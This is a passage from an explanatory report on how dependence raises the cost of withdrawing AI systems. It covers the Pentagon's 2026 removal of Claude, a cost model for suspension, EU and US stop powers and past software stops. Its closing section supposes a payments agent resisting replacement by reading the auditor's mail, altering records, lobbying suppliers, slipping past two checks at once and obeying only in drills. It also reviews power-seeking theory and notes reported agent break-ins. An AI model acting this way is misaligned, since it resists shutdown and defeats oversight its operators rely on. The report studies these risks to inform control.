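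A fallback costs money every year, whether or not the company needs it. Suppose keeping two clerks trained costs $120,000 a year and would reduce the cost of withdrawing the agent from $2 million to $500,000. The clerks save $1.5 million if a withdrawal happens, so they pay for themselves only if the chance of one exceeds 8% a year. A finance director who thinks the chance is 3% will let them go, which is the right decision on the company's own figures. If a failure would also hurt suppliers or the public, a regulator has grounds to require the fallback anyway.

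The fallback does not need to match the agent either. Chin and colleagues argue that people can keep control of what they care about even without direct control over an AI system. For the manufacturer, that means getting suppliers paid. If paying an invoice by hand takes five minutes, two clerks can handle 192 of the 400 requests a day. They would pay the suppliers closest to bankruptcy first, and the backlog would grow by 208 requests a day, reaching 2,080 after ten working days. The manufacturer could manage that for a week or two while it installed another agent, but it could not give up AI altogether without hiring at least three more clerks.

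## Removing Claude from the US military: a test of dependence in 2026

On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Department of Defense, ordered the department to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, within six months. The military kept using Claude during the phase-out, including in operations against Iran. By 12 October the department had confirmed that it no longer used any Anthropic product.

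### How Claude became part of military work

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of two lawsuits Anthropic later brought. Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks until early 2026. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

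Palantir, a defence software company, hosted Claude on those networks and used it in the Maven Smart System, its platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. McNamee, of the news site Capital Brief, cites a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was supplying and prioritising targets for the campaign in Iran.

Claude had little operational authority in this role. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the department used it more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It summarised information and had no connection to weapons, so only a person could act on its output. The military was therefore like a company that depends on an agent limited to writing drafts.

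Anthropic controlled the servers when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user. On the Pentagon's systems, it could not see what users asked Claude, alter a deployed model or shut it down, so the department and its contractors had to remove Claude themselves.

### Two limits in a contract

Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person approving each strike. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either prohibition. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions.

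Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

The Pentagon held that the law and the military chain of command should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and that a supplier should have no veto. It said it did not intend to use AI in either of the disputed ways, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request exceptions. A commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably find that unacceptable. Both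 sides could say they were keeping AI under control, but they disagreed about who should control it.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept and threatened that he could otherwise take one of two steps. He could either declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products an adversary could use for sabotage, and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat suggests how much the department valued Claude, whose "exquisite capabilities" Hegseth praised in the same meeting.

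### The order and its moving deadline

Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave departments that used it more heavily, such as Defense, six months. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Officials later narrowed that ban to work on defence contracts, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains.

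| Order | Issued by | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth | 27 August |
| 5 or 6 March | The department's chief information officer | About 2 September |
| 2 April | The chief information officer again | 29 September |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory, for its contractors | 1 September |

The March memo gave every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 26 March the district court temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order, and Hegseth's designation of Anthropic under one of the two laws he had used. The court left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means. A week later the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued a nearly identical memo that no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk and restarted the 180 days.

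The timing suggests that officials rewrote the memo because of the court's decision. If so, the lawsuit caused about four weeks of the delay, rather than the difficulty of removing Claude.

The order also took time to pass down the hierarchy. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, 49 days after the April memo, and the research laboratory sent its memo to contractors 49 days later. By then, more than half of the 180 days had passed, although the laboratory had apparently notified some contractors earlier.

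The laboratory asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August. Breaking Defense points out that a contractor may not know of every use. Software companies buy from and build on one another, so a firm can depend on Claude through an application whose maker never mentioned it. The manufacturer with the incomplete list of keys had the same problem, but it only had to search its own systems.

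### Minutes for the model, months for the work around it

Civilian agencies showed how quickly a system can be removed when little depends on it. The government's purchasing agency and its personnel office cut off Claude on the day the president ordered agencies to stop using it. It was no longer available at the Treasury by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the order, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

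The government moved this quickly by neglecting legal process. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that eight civilian agencies had acted unlawfully by carrying out an order that punished Anthropic for its public statements and gave it no chance to respond first. A slower procedure might have avoided that, but it would have left Claude running for longer.

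The delays in removing Claude came from what surrounded the model. Scientific American says that replacing the model itself on a classified network takes minutes, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that the swap is simple.

Any replacement for Claude needed security approval. In a Reuters report of 19 March, carried by Air Force Times, one contractor said that recertifying systems for military use could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the security contractor RunSafe, told Reuters that replacing an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, expected to need more than a month even to begin replacing the tools in use for Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

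Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software because Maven contained many prompts and workflows that people had written with Claude Code. Developers stood to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data. Staff in some offices went back to querying data by hand in Microsoft Excel, so they still had a fallback, though a slow one.

Users had to learn a new model's faults as well. People who have worked with Claude for months know which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. If she is right, human oversight weakens just after a switch, even when the new model is no worse.

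### Users who waited

Many users did not want to give Claude up. One contractor told Reuters that career IT staff hated the decision because they had only just made the military's users comfortable with AI. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. Each new workflow was one more to replace later, so the phase-out may have increased the military's dependence on Claude.

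Others expected the government to change its mind. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay removing Claude, hoping for a settlement before the six months ran out. Contractors had to choose between switching quickly to another supplier and stopping their use of Claude in a way that would let them return to it.

Teams had some reason to wait for a settlement before rebuilding. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. If a team thinks there is a 40% chance of a settlement, waiting saves it 40% of the cost of rebuilding on average, provided it still has time to finish if no settlement comes.

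This is resistance by people, but it is harder to judge how much they delayed the removal. Reuters spoke to them three weeks into the phase-out and did not count how many were waiting. One official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (Rozouvan and Barton, 2026) reports that the officer who directs the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven.

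The courts also gave users less and less reason to wait. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Hegseth's designation under the second law. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could overrule him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### How the removal ended

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026)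 quotes him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago".

The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the designations. On 27 August the district court struck down the designation it was reviewing. The government had first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the judge noted that it had since retreated from this claim and that no one disputed that the company lacked such access. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation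 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The removal didn't depend on either ruling. Even the judge who ruled for Anthropic wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier. The department was removing a tool from its own systems and contracts, which is legally much simpler than forcing a private company to remove one.

The Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using Claude. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, relays a BBC report that conflicts with Michael's account. Several sources told the BBC that Claude was still in use in early October, including for operations against Iran. They said it was being used to sort satellite and drone images and help identify possible targets, which is the kind of work Maven does.

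Both accounts could be true. Analysts may have been doing this work in other systems among the remaining 10%, or Palantir may have moved Maven's main workflows off Claude while some users kept access to it. Otherwise one account is wrong. Michael had reason to make the transition sound smooth, and unnamed sources who regretted losing Claude may have had reason to make it sound difficult.

Michael didn't explain what the 90% measured either. If it was a share of workloads, and teams moved the easy ones first, the last 10% may have been much of the difficulty. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems are not plug-and-play and removing them after integration is painful.

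### Resistance or compliance

The delay is evidence of dependence. Although the president and the defence secretary gave the order publicly, and people feared that ignoring it would hurt their careers, the department missed its first deadline by up to 46 days and its last by up to 13. For more than seven months, it kept using a product from a company that its leaders had called a danger to national security, because stopping at once would have been too disruptive. This fits the definition of lock-in, at least temporarily.

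But the outcome counts more strongly against the idea that such a system becomes impossible to remove in practice. The department removed Claude in about seven and a half months, on classified networks and during military operations, while many users objected. Saunders had expected a replacement to take 12 to 18 months. He may have been describing a wholly new system rather than a new model inside an existing one, but the difference also suggests that forecasts can overestimate how hard it will be to withdraw a system. Those forecasts often come from people who like the system or sell services around it.

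The department was also willing to replace its main AI model for a fairly modest reason. It wanted to remove two contractual limits on uses that it said it did not intend. It would presumably be willing to replace a model with a serious fault too.

The speed of the removal is a poor guide to how much harm it did. Vincent describes the migration as fast-tracked, and if reviewers hurried, security faults may appear later. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed restrictions on those systems, such as being unable to build agents. These remarks are not a test of whether the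 replacements do the work as well as Claude did.

### A removal under favourable conditions

The deployed copies of Claude could not change by themselves, and nobody reported that they acted against the order to remove them. The episode is therefore evidence about the people involved and the cost of removal, but it offers almost no evidence about how a more autonomous agent would respond to a restriction.

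The department also did not face an emergency, so the phase-out did not test how it would cope with losing Claude at once. Its leaders objected to Claude's terms of use but were content to let analysts keep relying on its answers for months. If they had instead discovered that Claude was misidentifying hospitals as military targets, they could have ordered everyone to stop using it that day, and users would have had less reason to hope for a reversal. But staff would have had to go back to Excel and manual analysis during a war, with no approved replacement ready.

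The Pentagon had substitutes for Claude partly by luck. If the dispute had arisen in early 2025, when no other large language model was publicly known to run on the classified networks, the Pentagon would probably have had to wait much longer for a replacement. Even in 2026, changing suppliers did not guarantee different terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's two limits, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI added restrictions on surveillance to its own agreement after a backlash from staff and the public.

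Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. With several suppliers already approved, it should be able to drop the next supplier faster. But its dependence on AI in general may be growing. One official told Vincent about an order that staff run every piece of work through AI at least once before handing it in.

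## When authorities can stop a system already in use

Unlike the Pentagon when it removed Claude, a regulator or court usually has to stop a system that somebody else runs. To do that, it needs the legal power to order a stop, knowledge of the fault, a technical means of carrying out the order, and the willingness to accept the downsides of withdrawing the system.

An authority may lack the knowledge, the power, the technical means or the willingness to stop a system, even when it has the other three. Suppose a manufacturer's AI agent is sending small suppliers' payments to the wrong accounts. A bank regulator may know about the fault but have no power over the manufacturer. The regulator that oversees the manufacturer may be unaware of the fault because each supplier has complained separately to the company. Even if that regulator finds out and orders a stop, the agent may keep making payments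 with an access key that nobody listed. And a regulator able to stop the agent immediately may still hold back because several hundred suppliers would go unpaid for a month.

Only the last of these situations is lock-in. If a legislature has never given anyone the power to stop a system, its continued use doesn't show that people depend on it too much to remove it. A new law could grant that power without the company hiring any staff.

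### When stopping costs more than the risk

The fourth condition again depends on whether the expected damage exceeds the withdrawal cost, W. In a simple model, the expected damage is p × H, where p is the probability that the system will cause serious harm if it stays in use and H is the size of that harm. The authority suspends the system when p × H is greater than W.

Imagine an AI system that balances a region's electricity supply. The regulator learns of a fault and thinks there is a 2% chance that it will cause a blackout costing $5 billion, so the expected harm is $100 million. In the system's first year, engineers still staff the old control room. Switching back would cost $20 million, and the regulator suspends the system. Five years later the control room has closed, switching back would cost $150 million, and the regulator lets the system run with the same fault. If the operator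 had kept a small crew trained and part of the control room open, switching back might cost only $60 million, and the regulator would again suspend the system.

The lowest probability at which the regulator acts is W/H, which is 0.4% when W is $20 million, 1.2% when it is $60 million and 3% when it is $150 million. Dependence raises W, so it has the same effect as a stricter standard of proof.

A low withdrawal cost also makes some disputes irrelevant. Suppose a blackout would cost $5 billion, and the operator puts its chance at 0.5% while outside engineers put it at 5%. The expected harm is then either $25 million or $250 million. If withdrawal costs $20 million, suspension is justified on either estimate, and the regulator needn't decide who is right. If it costs $150 million, suspension is justified only on the engineers' estimate, and the operator has good reason to argue for months.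 Counting past blackouts can't settle the argument if the system has never caused one.

Authorities may also have measures short of suspension. Requiring a person to confirm every large change in supply might cost $10 million and reduce the expected harm from $100 million to $30 million. A suspension costing $60 million would then cost more than the remaining harm it could be expected to prevent. An authority may therefore leave a faulty system running without having lost control of it.

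The model's biggest simplification is that it adds up monetary losses regardless of who bears them. If the blackout would mostly hurt households, and an official counts only a tenth of their losses, the official will put the expected harm at $10 million and leave the system on even when W is $20 million. An official who bears none of the withdrawal cost may make the opposite error and stop a useful system on weak evidence.

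Bank regulators face a similar problem, known as "too big to fail". They have the legal power to close an insolvent bank, but closing a very large one can ruin its creditors and bring down other banks, so governments often rescue it. Fear of this damage can also discourage lesser measures. Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, told senators in 2013 that the size of some banks made it difficult to prosecute them, because a criminal charge might damage the economy. He later denied that any bank was "too big to jail".

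Lenders charge a big bank less when they expect it to be rescued, which helps it grow. Similarly, an AI supplier has less reason to spend money on fixing rare faults if nobody dares to suspend its product. After the 2008 financial crisis, US law required the largest banks to plan for their own orderly closure, much as an exit plan prepares a company to give up an AI system. AI is easier to deal with in one respect, because customers of a suspended model can usually switch to a rival, whereas a failing bank can start a panic at healthy ones. However, if the rivals' models share the fault, customers have no sound alternative.

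### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act regulates both the means of stopping an AI system and the officials who can order it stopped. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to design them so that a person can oversee them and stop them safely. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

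Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority that finds a system in breach of the Act must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator doesn't, the authority must itself take provisional measures to restrict, withdraw or recall the system, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 79.5*. The 15 days begin only after the authority has evaluated the system, so they don't limit how long a fault can go unnoticed.

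A system can also comply with every rule and still be dangerous. If it is a high-risk system, the authority must make its operator remove the risk, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024).

Authorities can't yet use these powers fully. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Until then, an authority will struggle to find a hiring tool in breach of duties that don't yet bind its maker. It can still enforce the parts of the Act that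 already apply, such as the bans on certain practices.

A stand-alone system that reaches the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore keep an old hiring tool exempt by never improving it, which is a poor incentive. But suppliers change AI products so often that few will probably stay exempt for long.

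Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task), and it can fine a provider that refuses. The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Most of this would probably not apply to the manufacturer's payments agent, because the Act doesn't list paying suppliers as a high-risk use. A supplier that was never paid would have to sue under ordinary contract law.

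Authorities can also use laws that have little to do with AI. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls.

### What American law allows

No US federal law gives an official a general power to shut down a dangerous AI model, but some regulators can act within their own fields. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) notes that the Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device that uses AI or withdraw its authorisation. Rost also found that several jurisdictions had restricted or withdrawn software that predicts reoffending, and that they could do this through ordinary institutional channels because the software was simple. The main obstacle was that no single authority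 covered every place that used the software.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create a general power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to remain able to stop the model running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

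The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The company would have to obey while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the order would stand. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

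Under the bill, an emergency order is possible only after an incident has happened. This trigger is narrower than the model suggests it should be, since a 2% chance of a $5 billion blackout wouldn't be enough. The bill does direct the department to consider requiring milder responses to a credible risk, such as slowing the system down.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to another gap. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the agent was using an unreleased model during a test, and the bill excludes both incidents in structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The department might argue that once the agent escaped, the test was no longer "in a controlled environment", as the bill's definition of red-teaming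 requires. The unreleased model would still fall under the second exclusion.

The maximum fine for defying an order would be $20 million a day. A company that takes in $100 million a day from its model, or $36.5 billion a year, might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to lose its customers. But the department could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene.

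A shutdown order could be abrupt for people who rely on a model. *First Take*, from Gartner, a consultancy that sells advice on such problems, warns that an agent connected directly to one supplier's model would stop working at once. The bill requires the department to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether dependent operations could move to a backup or an earlier version, but it does not require customers to have a backup. If they have none, W may be so high that the Secretary never gives the order.

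The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their leadership, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse.

The government has shown that it can take a model out of use without such a law. The directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rested on export-control law, which governs the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and the company announced the shutdown that day. Anthropic said Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*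 (2026).

In this case, officials may not have met the knowledge condition. The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to get around the model's safeguards, and replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, officials who faced few of the consequences withdrew two widely used models on poor evidence. Anthropic also said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process based on technical facts.

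State laws are better at providing information about AI systems than at stopping them, and none of the three laws described here lets a state official order a model out of use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours from January 2027, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

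Reports can still lead to a system being stopped if customers, courts or a federal agency act on them. But a reporting deadline helps only after the company has noticed the problem. Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Australia's public health system in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September. A 72-hour rule that covered the intrusion would have made OpenAI report it weeks earlier, but would not have helped OpenAI discover it sooner.

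The federal government has preferred voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it calls for internal controls, outside evaluation and an independent committee of each company's board to review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Görgen, a critic of the pact, says no public authority receives the auditors' reports. Directors can already stop their own company's models, so the pact could help by alerting them to faults they don't know about, but it changes little if they know about a fault and think stopping the model would cost too much.

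### How long past stops took

Past cases are a better guide than laws to how authorities will act, because laws only describe what authorities are allowed to do. AI systems have not been in wide use for long, so three of the five cases below involve ordinary software.

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. That December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of roughly 45 years. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after. The FAA at first saw no basis for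 grounding the aircraft, but did so on 13 March, when new data showed similarities between the two flights.

Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise did not at first show it the part of the video in which the car dragged her. The department received the full video on 13 October and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless cars in all other cities.

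Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015 to find people who had been overpaid welfare. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone received benefits for half the year and then earned A$26,000 in a new job, the program would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she had no work, and calculate that she owed money. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that the law did not allow this method. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

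In 1999, Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Faults in the software could create false shortfalls in a branch's accounts, and the Post Office treated the shortfalls as evidence of theft. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches. In 2025, a public inquiry found that Post Office employees had known, or should have known, that the early system could make errors. The Post Office had ended these prosecutions by 2015, but branches were still using a version of Horizon in 2025.

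In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times since August that Waymo's driverless cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Some happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while the buses were running. Waymo refused, arguing that its cars injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers did. The district couldn't force the company to comply, and Texas law prevented the city from regulating driverless cars. In December Waymo issued a recall, but this was another software update, and the cars stayed in service. The district reported more violations in January.

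| System | AI? | Time from known fault to stop | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | No | 135 days from the first crash, 3 from the second | All flights |
| Cruise | Yes | 22 days from the accident | Driverless service |
| Robodebt | No | About five years from the legal advice | Averaging as the only basis for a debt |
| Horizon | No | More than ten years | Prosecutions, but not the software |
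| Waymo in Austin | Yes | No stop | Nothing, but Waymo changed its software |

The cases differ most clearly in who had the power to act. California's vehicle regulator lost nothing by suspending Cruise, but the Australian government was counting on more than A$1 billion of savings from Robodebt. The Post Office investigated the alleged thefts, brought many of the prosecutions itself and collected the missing money. In the Robodebt and Post Office cases, which took longer to stop, the organisation best informed about the fault also had the most to lose by admitting it.

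Robodebt and Horizon also harmed people one at a time, whereas a plane crash kills many people at once, in public. Each victim had to argue against a computer's figures, and English courts made this harder by presuming that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. A regulator can't estimate p if every failure looks like an individual's dishonesty.

Dependence on Horizon explains only part of the delay. The Post Office couldn't easily replace the system, and its attempt to build a successor ran late. But it could at any time have stopped treating Horizon's figures as proof of theft while keeping the system running. It held back mostly because admitting that earlier convictions might be wrong would be embarrassing and expensive.

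With the 737 MAX, only p changed. Grounding the fleet was as disruptive on 13 March as on 10 March, but after a second crash almost nobody could defend a low estimate of the risk. Foreign regulators also mattered because they could act without waiting for the FAA. In the Pentagon's removal of Claude, by contrast, officials were waiting for replacements that would lower W.

In these cases, AI systems were not consistently faster or slower to stop than other systems. California removed robotaxis, an AI system, within weeks, while two of the simplest programs stayed in use for years. That is mildly reassuring about AI, but W was low for the robotaxis because they were new and passengers could take another taxi. The Austin dispute is harder to judge. Nobody was hurt in the incidents the district reported, and if Waymo's comparison with human drivers was fair, removing its cars might have made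 the streets more dangerous at other times of day. Whether or not an order would have been wise, the district's inability to give one shows a gap in legal power.

Five cases can't establish general rules, especially when all five became famous because something went wrong. Regulators rarely make the news when they quickly and quietly persuade a company to withdraw a faulty product.

### A named person with a tested power to stop

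If the delays came largely from people who knew and did not act, one remedy is to make it somebody's job to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that organisations publish who can stop an AI system, not just recommend stopping it. They ask for a name, the date the arrangement took effect, and a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. They also ask that the organisation has used or tested the stop with an independent observer watching, because they consider a power that has never been used or tested to be only a claim.

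At the manufacturer, the treasurer might order a stop at 10 o'clock one Tuesday while an outside auditor watches the bank account. If another payment goes out at 10:20, the company has found its forgotten key without suffering a fraud. The drill would also replace a guess about W with a measurement. If managers believed that a two-day stop would cost $200,000 and the estimate from the drill is $50,000, they could justify stopping the agent over a much smaller fault. A short drill can't show what a month without the agent would cost. The operator of a power grid could also safely test only part of its system at a time.

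Naming a person does less to make that person willing to stop the system. If the treasurer stops the agent needlessly, every unpaid supplier will know by evening, but if she leaves it running and nothing goes wrong, no one will ask why she took the risk. She therefore has reason to wait until p is well above W/H. To address this problem, Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge a decision by the evidence available at the time, not by the outcome. They cite Toyota's factories, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the line without being punished. They also warn that judging people by results alone leads some surgeons to refuse the sickest patients to keep their death rates low.

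Stock exchanges, another of their examples, halt trading automatically when prices fall by a preset amount, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. The manufacturer could get around the treasurer's reluctance in the same way, by setting its agent to stop whenever more than five payments in a day go to new bank accounts. The treasurer would then have to justify restarting the agent rather than stopping it. Six false alarms a year at $20,000 each would cost $120,000, which is worth paying if the rule prevents a $2 million fraud at least once in about 16 years.

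Past cases only partly support the proposal to publish the name of the person who can stop a system. Australian ministers and senior officials had clear authority over Robodebt, and the head of the FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash. Their names were well known, but that did not lead to a prompt stop in either case. A published name can also become a formality, like the signature of a clerk who approves 400 payments a day. Systems were stopped sooner when somebody outside the organisation had the power to act and little to lose by using it.

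Rosenbacke and colleagues also want outside supervisors to have the power to stop a system in use, first through contracts and later through law. For now, they ask only that organisations publish their arrangements, because a single company can do that soon and without anyone else's agreement. This first step is realistic, but it postpones outside supervision, the part of the plan that the past cases support most strongly.

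## Systems that themselves act against restrictions

In the cases so far, no system tried to stay in use. Claude did nothing to remain on the Pentagon's networks, and Horizon ran for more than two decades because people kept it running. The argument that practical power accumulates doesn't depend on a system opposing correction. A company can widen an agent's access, stop checking its work, lose its own clerks and find the agent hard to withdraw, even if the agent obeys every command.

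### What opposition would add

Suppose the manufacturer decides to replace its payments agent, and the agent acts to prevent this. It already has much of what it needs, because it could resist oversight with the same access the company granted for its work. It reads the mailbox in which the auditor discusses the plan. It can change accounting entries that investigators would rely on, and it can write to suppliers, whose complaints might delay the decision.

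A system that acts against its restrictions also weakens safeguards that work well against ordinary faults. Suppose a clerk's review and the bank's fraud alarm each miss 10% of wrong payments. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of wrong payments get past both. But an agent that understood the two checks could send only the kind of wrong payment that both miss, so all of its wrong payments would get through.

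Rehearsals would also become less informative, because an agent that recognises the treasurer's order as a drill might comply and still resist a real order. With an obedient agent, the drill tests only the company's records and procedures, which work the same way in a drill as in a real stop.

### Why a system might resist being switched off

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and to acquire resources. His example is a chess-playing robot, which would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions, because it can't win games while it is off. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that a capable agent with a long-term objective may also protect its computing power, money, credentials and copies of itself "simply because losing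 those things would frustrate its ...".

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off now or stay on and later settle in one of nine other final states, and it cares only about which state it ends up in. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, staying on is the better choice for nine goals in ten. Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind for environments in which staying on leaves more options open.

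The theorems concern agents that choose the best action for their goal in a simplified world they can fully observe. A trained model may not pursue any single goal so consistently. Developers also don't pick goals at random. If training gives the payments agent the goal of paying today's batch and then stopping, it will rank being off highest, even though most other goals would favour staying on. The results give a reason to look for resistance, especially in agents with long and open-ended tasks, but they don't establish that trained models will resist.

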